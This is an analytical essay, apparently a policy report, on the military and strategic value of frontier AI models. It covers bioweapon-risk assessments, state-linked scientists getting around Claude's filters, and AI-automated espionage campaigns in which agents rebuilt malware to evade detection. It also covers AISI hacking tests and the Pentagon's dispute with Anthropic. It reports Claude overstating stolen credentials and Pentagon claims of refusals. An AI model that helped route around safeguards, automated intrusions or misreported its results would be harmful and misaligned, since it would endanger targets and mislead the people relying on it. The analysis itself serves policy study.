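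On 1 September 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1, like the version before it, has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2, a judgement the company holds "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, notes that the judgement depends heavily on tests with human participants. These tests are slow and expensive, which partly explains why they have so few participants.

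A state might also get hold of a model without its safeguards. Anthropic wrote in June that a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of doing so if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the model's parameters. The company did not think such states were making this a priority.

### State-supported scientists who used Claude

Five biology cases in Anthropic's September threat report show what some working scientists have asked a model to do. In at least four of them, the research had links to a state. Anthropic withholds the countries, institutions and biological agents involved, and says it does not assert that the scientists intended harm. All the scientists got around its ban on users in their region.

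One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a dangerous animal virus. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two weak ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that they gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The research group probably already had samples of the virus and would presumably have gone ahead without Claude, perhaps a little more slowly.

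Another user had Opus 5, a much stronger model, draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The application was for a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities, and its stated aim was to weaken a virus. Such work is useful for vaccines, but the same knowledge could help someone to strengthen a virus. The laboratory would still have to do the experiments. If the hypothesis was good, the model contributed to the science, but Anthropic does not report what a reviewer thought of it.

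A third case shows that one company's refusal may do little to hinder a state. A software platform gave dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutes, covert access to American models. One user wanted help with a grant application for research, planned at a military institute, that could make a virus more transmissible. Anthropic's filter blocked the requests, but the platform's developer had arranged for a competitor's model to receive any requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator returned within days. For these scientists, Claude added value only on questions that it would answer and where it did better than the competitor's model.

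The last two researchers used Claude to help catalogue or redesign natural toxins by computer, in projects with largely medical aims. Anthropic's filters mostly let this through because they are meant to keep novices away from known weapons. One of the two told Claude to describe some substances vaguely in progress reports for a national research programme. The researcher may have been trying to hide weapons work, or just protecting unpublished results.

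Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether the military institute's research was meant for weapons (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). In the same article, Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the threat report before publication, went further than the evidence by calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

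Records of conversations with a model may never be enough to establish intent. Most of Biopreparat's researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work, because nobody had told them the programme's purpose. If they had been able to consult a model, their questions would have looked innocent.

### Would a better biological weapon be worth having?

Even if a model helped a nuclear-armed state make a better biological weapon, the state probably could not compel or deter much more than before. It can already threaten any city with nuclear weapons, which work at once and do not spread from person to person. A biological weapon would deter rivals only if they knew about it, and a state that revealed one would be admitting a breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. A contagious disease can also spread back to the country that released it. When President Nixon renounced biological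 weapons in 1969, one reason he gave was that their consequences were unpredictable and might be uncontrollable.

Agents that do not spread between people avoid most of this danger, but armies have not found them very useful either. In the exchange that Eden and colleagues published, Hymans observes that a battlefield weapon needs precise targeting and quick, predictable effects, and must not endanger friendly troops. A weapon of mass death has none of these requirements and may be easier to make. The American programme ran for almost three decades without producing a weapon that suited military doctrine. A model might improve predictions of how an agent would behave, but a state would want to check those predictions in large outdoor tests, which are hard to hide.

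The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme when it already had thousands of nuclear warheads, so some of its leaders must have thought biological weapons worth the risk. Weber says that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing them. This may be evidence that biological weapons do something for a state that nuclear weapons cannot, though weapons programmes also survive because the people who run them want to keep their budgets.

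The main advantage of biological weapons over nuclear ones is that a state can use them in secret. An outbreak may look natural, as Anthropic notes about one of the viruses in its cases, so a state might hope to weaken a rival's army or economy without provoking retaliation. South Africa's programme is a precedent on a much smaller scale. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts it as a failure because it never produced a weapon that could cause mass casualties. Hymans replies that its main task was to develop assassination weapons, and that death squads linked to the apartheid regime used them extensively.

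A covert programme is also where a model might add most. Secrecy hampers a programme by keeping specialists apart and limiting whom it can recruit. If a small team could get from a model the advice it would otherwise have to seek from outsiders, fewer people would need to know that the programme existed. Nobody has shown that a model can do this for weapons work, but the crop exercise, in which generalists did about as well as specialists, is a reason to take the possibility seriously.

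A state cannot extract concessions with an attack it denies making. It can only hope to weaken its rival, and if the disease is contagious, it cannot control how far it spreads. The rival will have its own models to help it investigate the outbreak and plan a response. An engineered agent may also carry signs of its design, so the more a model helped alter it, the harder it might be to pass the outbreak off as natural. If the rival identified the attacker, it might retaliate with nuclear weapons. Assassination avoids most of these problems, but states already know how to poison people, so a frontier model would add little.

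## State hacking: a field with few material limits

A state can often deny breaking into a rival's computers, just as it can often deny a covert biological attack, but hacking needs no factory or open-air trials. The product is software, which its makers can test within minutes on a copy of the target system, and extra copies cost nothing. Most of the expense is skilled people, who study systems, write programs and spend weeks inside other people's networks. Anthropic names two historical constraints on hacking operations: the supply of working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in someone else's software, and the supply of operators skilled enough to use them.

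A frontier model could relieve both constraints, so it would probably speed up hacking more than the development of any weapon that has to be manufactured. Some delays would remain, because an attacker may still have to find obscure equipment to practise on or wait for an official to open a message.

### What models can do in tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from AISI's parent department, DSIT, says that models succeeded at under 9 per cent of apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and around 50 per cent by 2025. Before April 2025 no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* put that model's success rate on such tasks at 73 per cent.

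These tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion combines dozens of steps. AISI therefore built simulated networks for models to take over. The first, The Last Ones, represents a company and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Cooling Tower represents an industrial control system. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as having no intentionally planted way in.

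| Simulated network | Model | Result published | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | none |
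| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

On The Last Ones, the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the newer version was better, though its success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, points the same way. The Zero Energy results leave much less room for luck. The older OpenAI model failed every time, and its successor succeeded in every run that went to completion. (An unrelated fault cut a twelfth run short, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.)

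AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026, every 4.7 months. These rates equal 2.8-fold and nearly sixfold growth per year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend.

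The estimates are rough because AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the task set can no longer measure the limit of its ability. AISI also limited how much text each model could process per task to keep the results comparable over the years, which makes recent models look weaker than they are.

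Each attempt is already cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Fifteen hours is not especially fast, but one person can start a hundred runs at once. Those runs would cost about $17,000 in computing, less than the $20,000 a month that Generous and colleagues allowed for a single mathematician.

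### The missing defenders

In The Last Ones, the model starts with a foothold inside the network. The network has no defensive software and nobody watching for intruders, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside.

Some of these objections apply less to Zero Energy, which AISI built with help from outside specialists and whose computers ran automated protection. But it still had no security team to detect and respond to the attack, and AISI had turned off one of the main protections in Windows for technical reasons. A configuration error also gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to reach for themselves. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most real ones, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. However, a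 human expert steering the model might have done better, and AISI did not measure that.

Peter Haigh, deputy technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help.

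The absence of defenders matters more for espionage than for theft, because an intelligence service often wants to read a ministry's mail for months without being noticed, whereas a criminal who wants a customer database may need only a few hours. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, suggests that models are improving much less at evading detection than at finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52 per cent on evading detection, up from 51. It did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

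### Two espionage campaigns

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing programs and directed it at about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved a few important steps. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a study of misuse that Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) wrote for Anthropic, confirms that the group broke into government and critical infrastructure networks in several countries.

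If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. That is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and somebody had to check them. Only a few of the 30 attempted intrusions succeeded. The operators could probably have carried out most of the individual steps themselves. Guru and colleagues count 30 techniques in the campaign, and several low-risk users of Claude had employed at least as many. The campaign was unusual because the group had built software around the model that let it move from one stage of an attack to the next without waiting for instructions.

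The Russian operation in the September 2026 threat report is better evidence of what a first-rate intelligence service gains from frontier AI. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the operator to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly government, military and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and drone manufacturers.

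Claude helped at every stage, from compiling lists of targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The gain in speed was clearest when a security product began to detect one of the group's programs. AI agents noticed this, then altered and rebuilt the program until it went undetected. Attackers used to have to spend time on new tools each time defenders identified the old ones, but the group had automated much of that work. Altering a program helps to hide it but does not hide the intruder's behaviour once inside, so the result is compatible with Irregular's finding.

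The operation scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations, and one part of it took email records from at least eight organisations in various countries. The operation also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. The human operators stepped in mostly to adjust the automated procedures.

But Midnight Blizzard could already carry out serious espionage without a model. In 2020 it entered at least nine American federal agencies through a tampered update to SolarWinds software, one of the most damaging intrusions on record. Anthropic says a campaign like the new one would have required many skilled operators even a year earlier. It does not report how many people took part this time, so we cannot calculate how much labour the model saved. The model probably let each operator run more operations but added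 little that the service could not already do.

Both groups had to build their own systems for directing the model, which is no longer necessary. ARTEX, a free program published in July 2026, lets an operator set a goal and leaves the planning and most of the execution to AI agents. It works with any model. Microsoft reported in November that several Chinese and North Korean state groups were using it, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). One of the Chinese groups, Storm-0940, gained privileged access to an organisation less than three hours after first targeting it.

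These attacks were fast and clumsy. Storm-0940 tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 customers of one software company, and Microsoft said that most of its targeting failed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*. At its peak the group made 2,900 failed sign-in attempts a minute, which any competent security team should notice. Microsoft found that ARTEX uses only well-known techniques and by default does nothing to hide them. The NCSC expects that later programs of this kind may be harder to detect.

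### If everyone gets the same skills

The evidence that models help states also supports an objection to the models' strategic value. If a model lets a lone operator do what once required a state service, the state's relative advantage shrinks, even as its own hackers become more productive. Anthropic's threat report comes close to making this objection when it claims that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between well-funded state operations and individuals, and that the quality of an attack no longer reveals who is behind it.

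In one of its cases, a single French-speaking activist used Claude to find and exploit a previously undocumented flaw in website software, broke into at least four sites, and elsewhere took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. In another, a group in the Chinese city of Changsha, including two undergraduates, used Claude to search for flaws around the clock. One of their automated searches found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, all in equipment that organisations use to run and protect their networks. Previously unknown flaws like these used to be among the scarcest assets a state service had.

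Some statistical evidence also supports this. Guru and colleagues scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking, and found a correlation of only 0.28 between a user's technical skill and the rest of the risk score, so skill accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation. But the score measures how worrying a case is, based partly on harm that might have followed, and doesn't measure uplift directly. The sample also excludes users Anthropic failed to catch, who may well be the most skilled.

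Criminals and Chinese intelligence contractors can now start with the same free AI hacking program, ARTEX. The FBI warned in November that it could let people with limited expertise attack several organisations at once, and hackers used it to steal the personal details of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that investigators had counted more than 130 variants of the program in use by late November.

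How far this erodes a state's lead depends on whether the model multiplies what people can do or replaces a skill they lack. Suppose a state has 500 capable hackers and a criminal group has five. If a model makes each of them ten times as productive, the ratio is still 100 to 1 and the absolute gap has grown. If the model instead brings 45 group members who could not hack up to the standard of the original five, the group has 50 capable hackers and the ratio falls to 10 to 1. But the state can recruit novices too. One of the Changsha students was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company, so a model that makes novices capable may also enlarge the pool from which a state hires.

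The main reply to the objection is that skill was only part of the state's advantage. A state also knows which targets matter, has other ways of reaching them, and can use what it steals. The Russian operation shows all three. It compromised companies that run hotel wifi, then combined guest records with data from guests' devices to find Ukrainian officials and drone makers. It also stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built and who supplied the parts. That knowledge is very useful to a country that makes drones and is at war. The French activist, by contrast, built a search engine for exposing people's personal details.

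In a similar case reported in November 2026, hackers breached an unclassified CIA system in which analysts study public information. The documents had little value, but the analysts' searches could reveal which countries and weapons American intelligence was watching, and where it was not looking. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that investigators suspect China but have not confirmed it. This information might be very valuable to a government preparing a surprise, though a criminal would have trouble using it.

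On balance, the reply seems right about espionage, where models complement a state's other sources and its industry. It is much weaker for disruption, because someone who only wants to take a ministry offline needs no analysts and can choose whichever ministry has the weakest defences. Small states and criminal groups will probably catch up most with the major states there. The extra attacks may also help the major services hide their own operations, since investigators will find it harder to tell which attacks are the work of a state.

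### The defenders' head start

A model that finds software flaws also helps those who can repair them. Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding flaws that others had overlooked, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. It therefore limited access at first to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could search their own software before attackers had anything comparable. The security company XBOW tested Mythos and found that the number of missed flaws fell by 42 per cent, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. An attacker needs only one flaw, however, and this large improvement still leaves 58 undetected for every 100 missed before.

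OpenAI did something similar in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer security requests and is open only to vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that many defenders had complained of refusals.

The value of a head start depends on how long it lasts. According to the NCSC, open-weight models lag the frontier by four to six months, so anyone may be able to run a model with Astra's hacking ability during 2027. If the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, this lag means the best model can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.4 times as long as the best open one can. In the Zero Energy results, OpenAI's models went from no successes to 11 out of 11 in one generation, so even a small average lead can determine whether an attacker can break into a particular network.

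Defenders can find a flaw faster than they can fix it, because the software company has to write a correction and every user has to install it. The NCSC now tells organisations to install updates within hours, and to replace or disconnect exposed systems that they cannot update. Old industrial and military equipment often cannot be updated. Attacking it is almost entirely digital work, while the defender may have to wait for new hardware, a maintenance period or a budget. This reduces the net gain from a good model for an established state, which has a great deal of old equipment to protect.

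States keep collections of software flaws that they have discovered and not disclosed. A flaw loses much of its value when defenders find it too and the software company fixes it. The agencies with the largest collections have the most to lose, so releasing a model only to defenders may hurt an American or Chinese agency more than a criminal who never had such a collection.

An American executive order of June 2026 made cyber capability the trigger for government review of AI models. The choice makes sense, since testers can measure this capability directly and an attacker can use the model's output without building anything. But an American review can do little about a capable model that a foreign company publishes, and ARTEX will run on that model too.

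### Do the gains amount to strategic value?

The case for strategic value is stronger for cyber operations than for the physical weapons in earlier cases on the first three of the four questions. The bottleneck was skilled labour, which models can supply. The better models succeeded where the next best failed, at least in tests. Their output has also worked outside tests, against real governments. On the fourth question, it is much less clear whether that output has changed what one state can do to another.

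The attacks of late 2026 were a considerable nuisance. The European Commission detected one on 22 October and shut down several applications, most of which were working again by 19 November, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). Another disrupted Britain's welfare and pensions department and took some services offline. Canada lost its export permit system and restored it three days later. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) lists further incidents in Italy, Switzerland, Czechia and the United States. There is no public sign that any of these governments gave way to a foreign state as a result, and Canada did not name the attackers. Secrecy makes it hard to extract concessions, as it does with a covert biological attack.

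Spying has a stronger claim to strategic value, though it works slowly. Stolen designs can save an arms industry years of work, and a state that knows what its rival has failed to notice may be able to prepare an attack unseen. Yet the greatest recent success of this kind owed little or nothing to frontier models. By December 2024 the Chinese group Salt Typhoon had compromised at least eight American telecommunications companies and listened to the calls of selected people in government and politics. For a state that can already do this, a model that allows five times as many operations may mostly yield more material of lower value, since its intelligence service presumably began with the best targets. The benefit would be greater if the service had lacked the staff to attempt some important targets.

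Sabotage could matter more. Stuxnet, the best-known precedent, is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, which set the Iranian programme back but did not stop it. Its makers reportedly tested it on real centrifuges of the same type, so even this digital weapon depended on physical equipment and unusually good intelligence. A model can write such a program faster, but the state still has to find out exactly what is installed in the other country's plant. The newer Mythos Preview's three successes on Cooling Tower, a simulation with no defenders, suggest that models will help with attacks on industrial systems, although a guarded enrichment plant would be a much harder target.

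The timing of an attack can make a temporary effect decisive. A rival that loses its railways or air-defence network for three days in peacetime repairs them and improves its security, but losing them for three days at the start of an invasion of Taiwan might determine whether help arrives in time. The attacker would need to have broken into the right networks beforehand and remained undetected, which is where Irregular found the least progress. It would also have to trust that its access still worked on the day, after the rival had spent months using its own models to look for intruders. A few months' lead in AI could be enough, but planners could not count on that and might hesitate to start a war that depended on it. The stakes would be higher still against a nuclear-armed rival, particularly if an intrusion reached the systems that control its nuclear forces.

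## What the Pentagon has done to obtain and use frontier models

The Pentagon runs the best-equipped armed forces in the world, so its efforts to get frontier models are evidence of what such models are worth to a state that already has plenty of weapons. In 2026 it used Claude to help plan strikes on Iran while banning Anthropic from its contracts. This suggests the Pentagon values having a frontier model but doesn't think any one company's model is worth many concessions.

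### From the first contracts to an "AI-first" force

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified American networks, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS. It did so through a partnership with the software company Palantir, announced in November 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a $200 million contract, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). That sum was a ceiling, and Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer.

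These are small amounts for the Pentagon. Two hundred million dollars is about the price of two F-35 fighters, and the four ceilings total less than 0.1 per cent of a year's defence budget. But a price is only a lower limit on what the buyer thinks a product is worth, and the companies may have charged little to win a prestigious customer.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" force. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, published his strategy, which set up seven projects. One was to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Another was to give all three million military and civilian staff access to leading models through a platform called GenAI.mil. A third, Open Arsenal, was meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years",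 which seems possible only for weapons that need just a software change.

Hegseth also wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release. Installing a model on the classified supercomputer at Los Alamos had taken most of a year. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and gave officials 180 days to start writing "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

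### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon accepted these limits in 2025, but early in 2026 it asked Anthropic to drop them and allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Hegseth gave his department six months to stop using the company's products, and President Trump ordered other federal agencies to stop as well.

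On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon argues that it cannot depend on a supplier that might forbid a lawful operation. As evidence, it told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Officials feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

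Anthropic says the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about the limits. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after installation.

On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one of the two designations against Anthropic, partly as unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind the second designation covers risks from "any person", while the law behind the first concerns adversaries, so the appeals court did not need to find hostile intent. The Pentagon can therefore keep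 Claude out of its systems and contracts.

Seventeen former national security officials have asked the full appeals court to reconsider, calling the process a sham and pointing to the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant one (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

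### The June memorandum and the replacement of Claude

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a memorandum Trump signed on 5 June, applied much of the Pentagon's position to all national security agencies. They must buy the most advanced models from several suppliers and close the gap between what the public and their own staff can use. They must also ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or alter a system that troops depend on. If a company repeatedly violates these policies, agencies must end its contracts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many people saw this as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

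A government would be unlikely to go to such lengths to secure its wartime supply of models if it found them merely convenient. The memorandum also lets agencies grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons including operational needs, so officials probably expected some products to be hard to replace.

Accounts differ on how hard it was to replace Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the work in Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, had moved "months ago". He told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok far faster than either (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the change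 had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

The Pentagon announced in October that it had stopped using Claude. Its official statement, which a spokesperson gave to MeriTalk for *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, says only that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Anonymous sources told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence a week before the announcement, and that Claude had been part of Maven. One said that staff had used Anthropic's tools, including the Mythos models, throughout the dispute, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish summary of the BBC's report.

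Michael would be embarrassed if the ban had hurt operations, and Palantir sells its software partly on the claim that it works with any model. The anonymous sources may have liked Claude and resented losing it. The removal was planned for six months but took about eight.

### How a language model fits into Maven

Maven Smart System is a Palantir product that grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Separate computer-vision models, trained to recognise military objects, draw boxes around possible targets. An operator can select a target, compare the aircraft and missiles within reach, order a strike and watch the result on the same screen.

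The language model works on top of all this. It answers typed questions about the data, summarises documents, looks for patterns in thousands of detections, suggests courses of action and helps to write one-page reports for senior officers. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that commentators were wrong to treat Claude as the main driver of American targeting, because Maven was the more important system and Claude was only one part of it.

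### What the military did with it in 2026

Journalists have reported that the military used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but not what Claude did. More is known about the war with Iran. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had counted more than 13,000 by 9 April. The average after the first day was about 300 a day, which is a better guide to the pace American forces could sustain because planners had presumably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance.

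Claims about how much AI helped come from officials, Palantir and anonymous sources. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ quoted the head of Central Command, and Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reported figures from Palantir's Sankar. The anonymous accounts appear in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which CSIS cites, and in a *Washington Post* report relayed by The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.

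| Claim | Who made it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Work that took hours or days now takes seconds | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command | Advanced AI tools in general |
| About 20 people matched a targeting cell that had over 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war | A published assessment of army exercises in 2023–24 | Maven before Claude reached classified networks |
| One person plans 1,000 strikes in four hours, against 50 people in two weeks before | Shyam Sankar of Palantir | The targeting process as a whole |
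| Language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision | An unnamed official at the agency that analyses satellite imagery | Language models alone |
| The system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them | Unnamed sources | Maven with Claude in it |

Claude did not contribute to the best-documented gain, which came from the exercises. The only figure for the gain from language models alone comes from an anonymous source, and nobody has published the measurements behind it. If that figure is right and the two gains multiply, a task that once took 100 minutes would take 10 with computer vision and 2 with a language model as well. Computer vision would then account for 90 of the 98 minutes saved, though the other 8 could still matter when the target is a missile launcher that is about to move.

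Sankar's figure is the most dramatic, and it comes from the seller. One person planning 1,000 strikes in four hours has about 14 seconds for each, and nobody can confirm in that time that a building's recorded use is still correct. Either the comparison leaves out much of the work, because other people had already checked the targets, or nobody had properly checked them, which would be a more serious problem.

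CSIS describes the 1,000 targets of the first day as ten times what was possible before Maven. But a force can only strike that many if it has the aircraft and missiles. The Navy has bought fewer than 200 Tomahawk cruise missiles in most recent years, so faster targeting can soon leave commanders waiting for ammunition. This supports the claim that the software complements existing weapons, since it would be worth much less to a state with 50 missiles. The dependence on ammunition also limits the software's strategic value. The press was still describing a war with Iran in September, long after the 13,000th strike.

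### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawks hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 123 children. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard base. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but entered them in a system not connected to the database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

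The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Officials involved in it told Bloomberg that rushing to open the war with an overwhelming attack had left too little time to check targets, and that the Pentagon had cut staff who work to protect civilians. They also said that some people at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Sankar denied that people had relied too heavily on Maven and thought human error was likely. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that former officials also blamed people more than software.

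None of the reports shows that an AI model chose the school, and Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know whether Claude played any part in the strike. A better model would not have helped unless it could read the analyst's 2019 note. A language model with access to both systems might well have detected the contradiction, and Palantir has since added AI agents that check for such inconsistencies. The failure therefore resulted largely from disconnected records and missing checks. It also did political damage, because a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

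### What the Pentagon's behaviour proves

The Pentagon's enthusiasm for frontier models may reflect a fear of falling behind rather than the models' value. Hegseth's strategy describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and a department that is afraid of losing a race will buy models before it knows what they are good for. Its enthusiasm is therefore not evidence that the models matter, though buying early may be sensible, since waiting for proof could put the department at a disadvantage if they do.

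Heavy use is also a poor measure of value because people may use AI out of fashion or under orders, whether or not it helps. Under the strategy, exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI risk a budget review. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring work into the official's office unless they have run it through AI at least once. The strategy also calls for measures of AI's effect on missions, which would be far better evidence if the Pentagon published them.

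The dispute with Anthropic was partly about the Pentagon's bargaining position with other suppliers. If it had accepted one company's limits, others could have asked for their own, so it had a reason to refuse even if it never wanted to use Claude for either purpose. Michael has also said that relying on a single model was a mistake in itself, because any supplier might fall behind.

The Pentagon's most informative decision was probably to keep using Claude in a war after calling it a security risk. Officials would hardly have accepted that embarrassment if they could have managed without Claude immediately. This shows that switching suddenly would have been difficult, but not that Claude was better than its rivals. A company that depends on one accounting program would also have trouble replacing it in the middle of the tax year, even if another program were just as good.

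If Michael and Sankar are right about the replacement, Claude therefore looks only slightly more valuable than the next-best model, at least for the work in Maven. Having a frontier model could still be much more valuable than having none, but the dispute is no evidence either way, because the Pentagon always had at least one.

### The absorption argument

Armed forces often take years to turn a new technology into an advantage. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers required expensive ships and a new way of fighting. Britain built the first ones, but the American and Japanese navies did more to reorganise around them, and few other countries followed. Suicide bombing was cheap, and many newer groups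 adopted it, but long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not.

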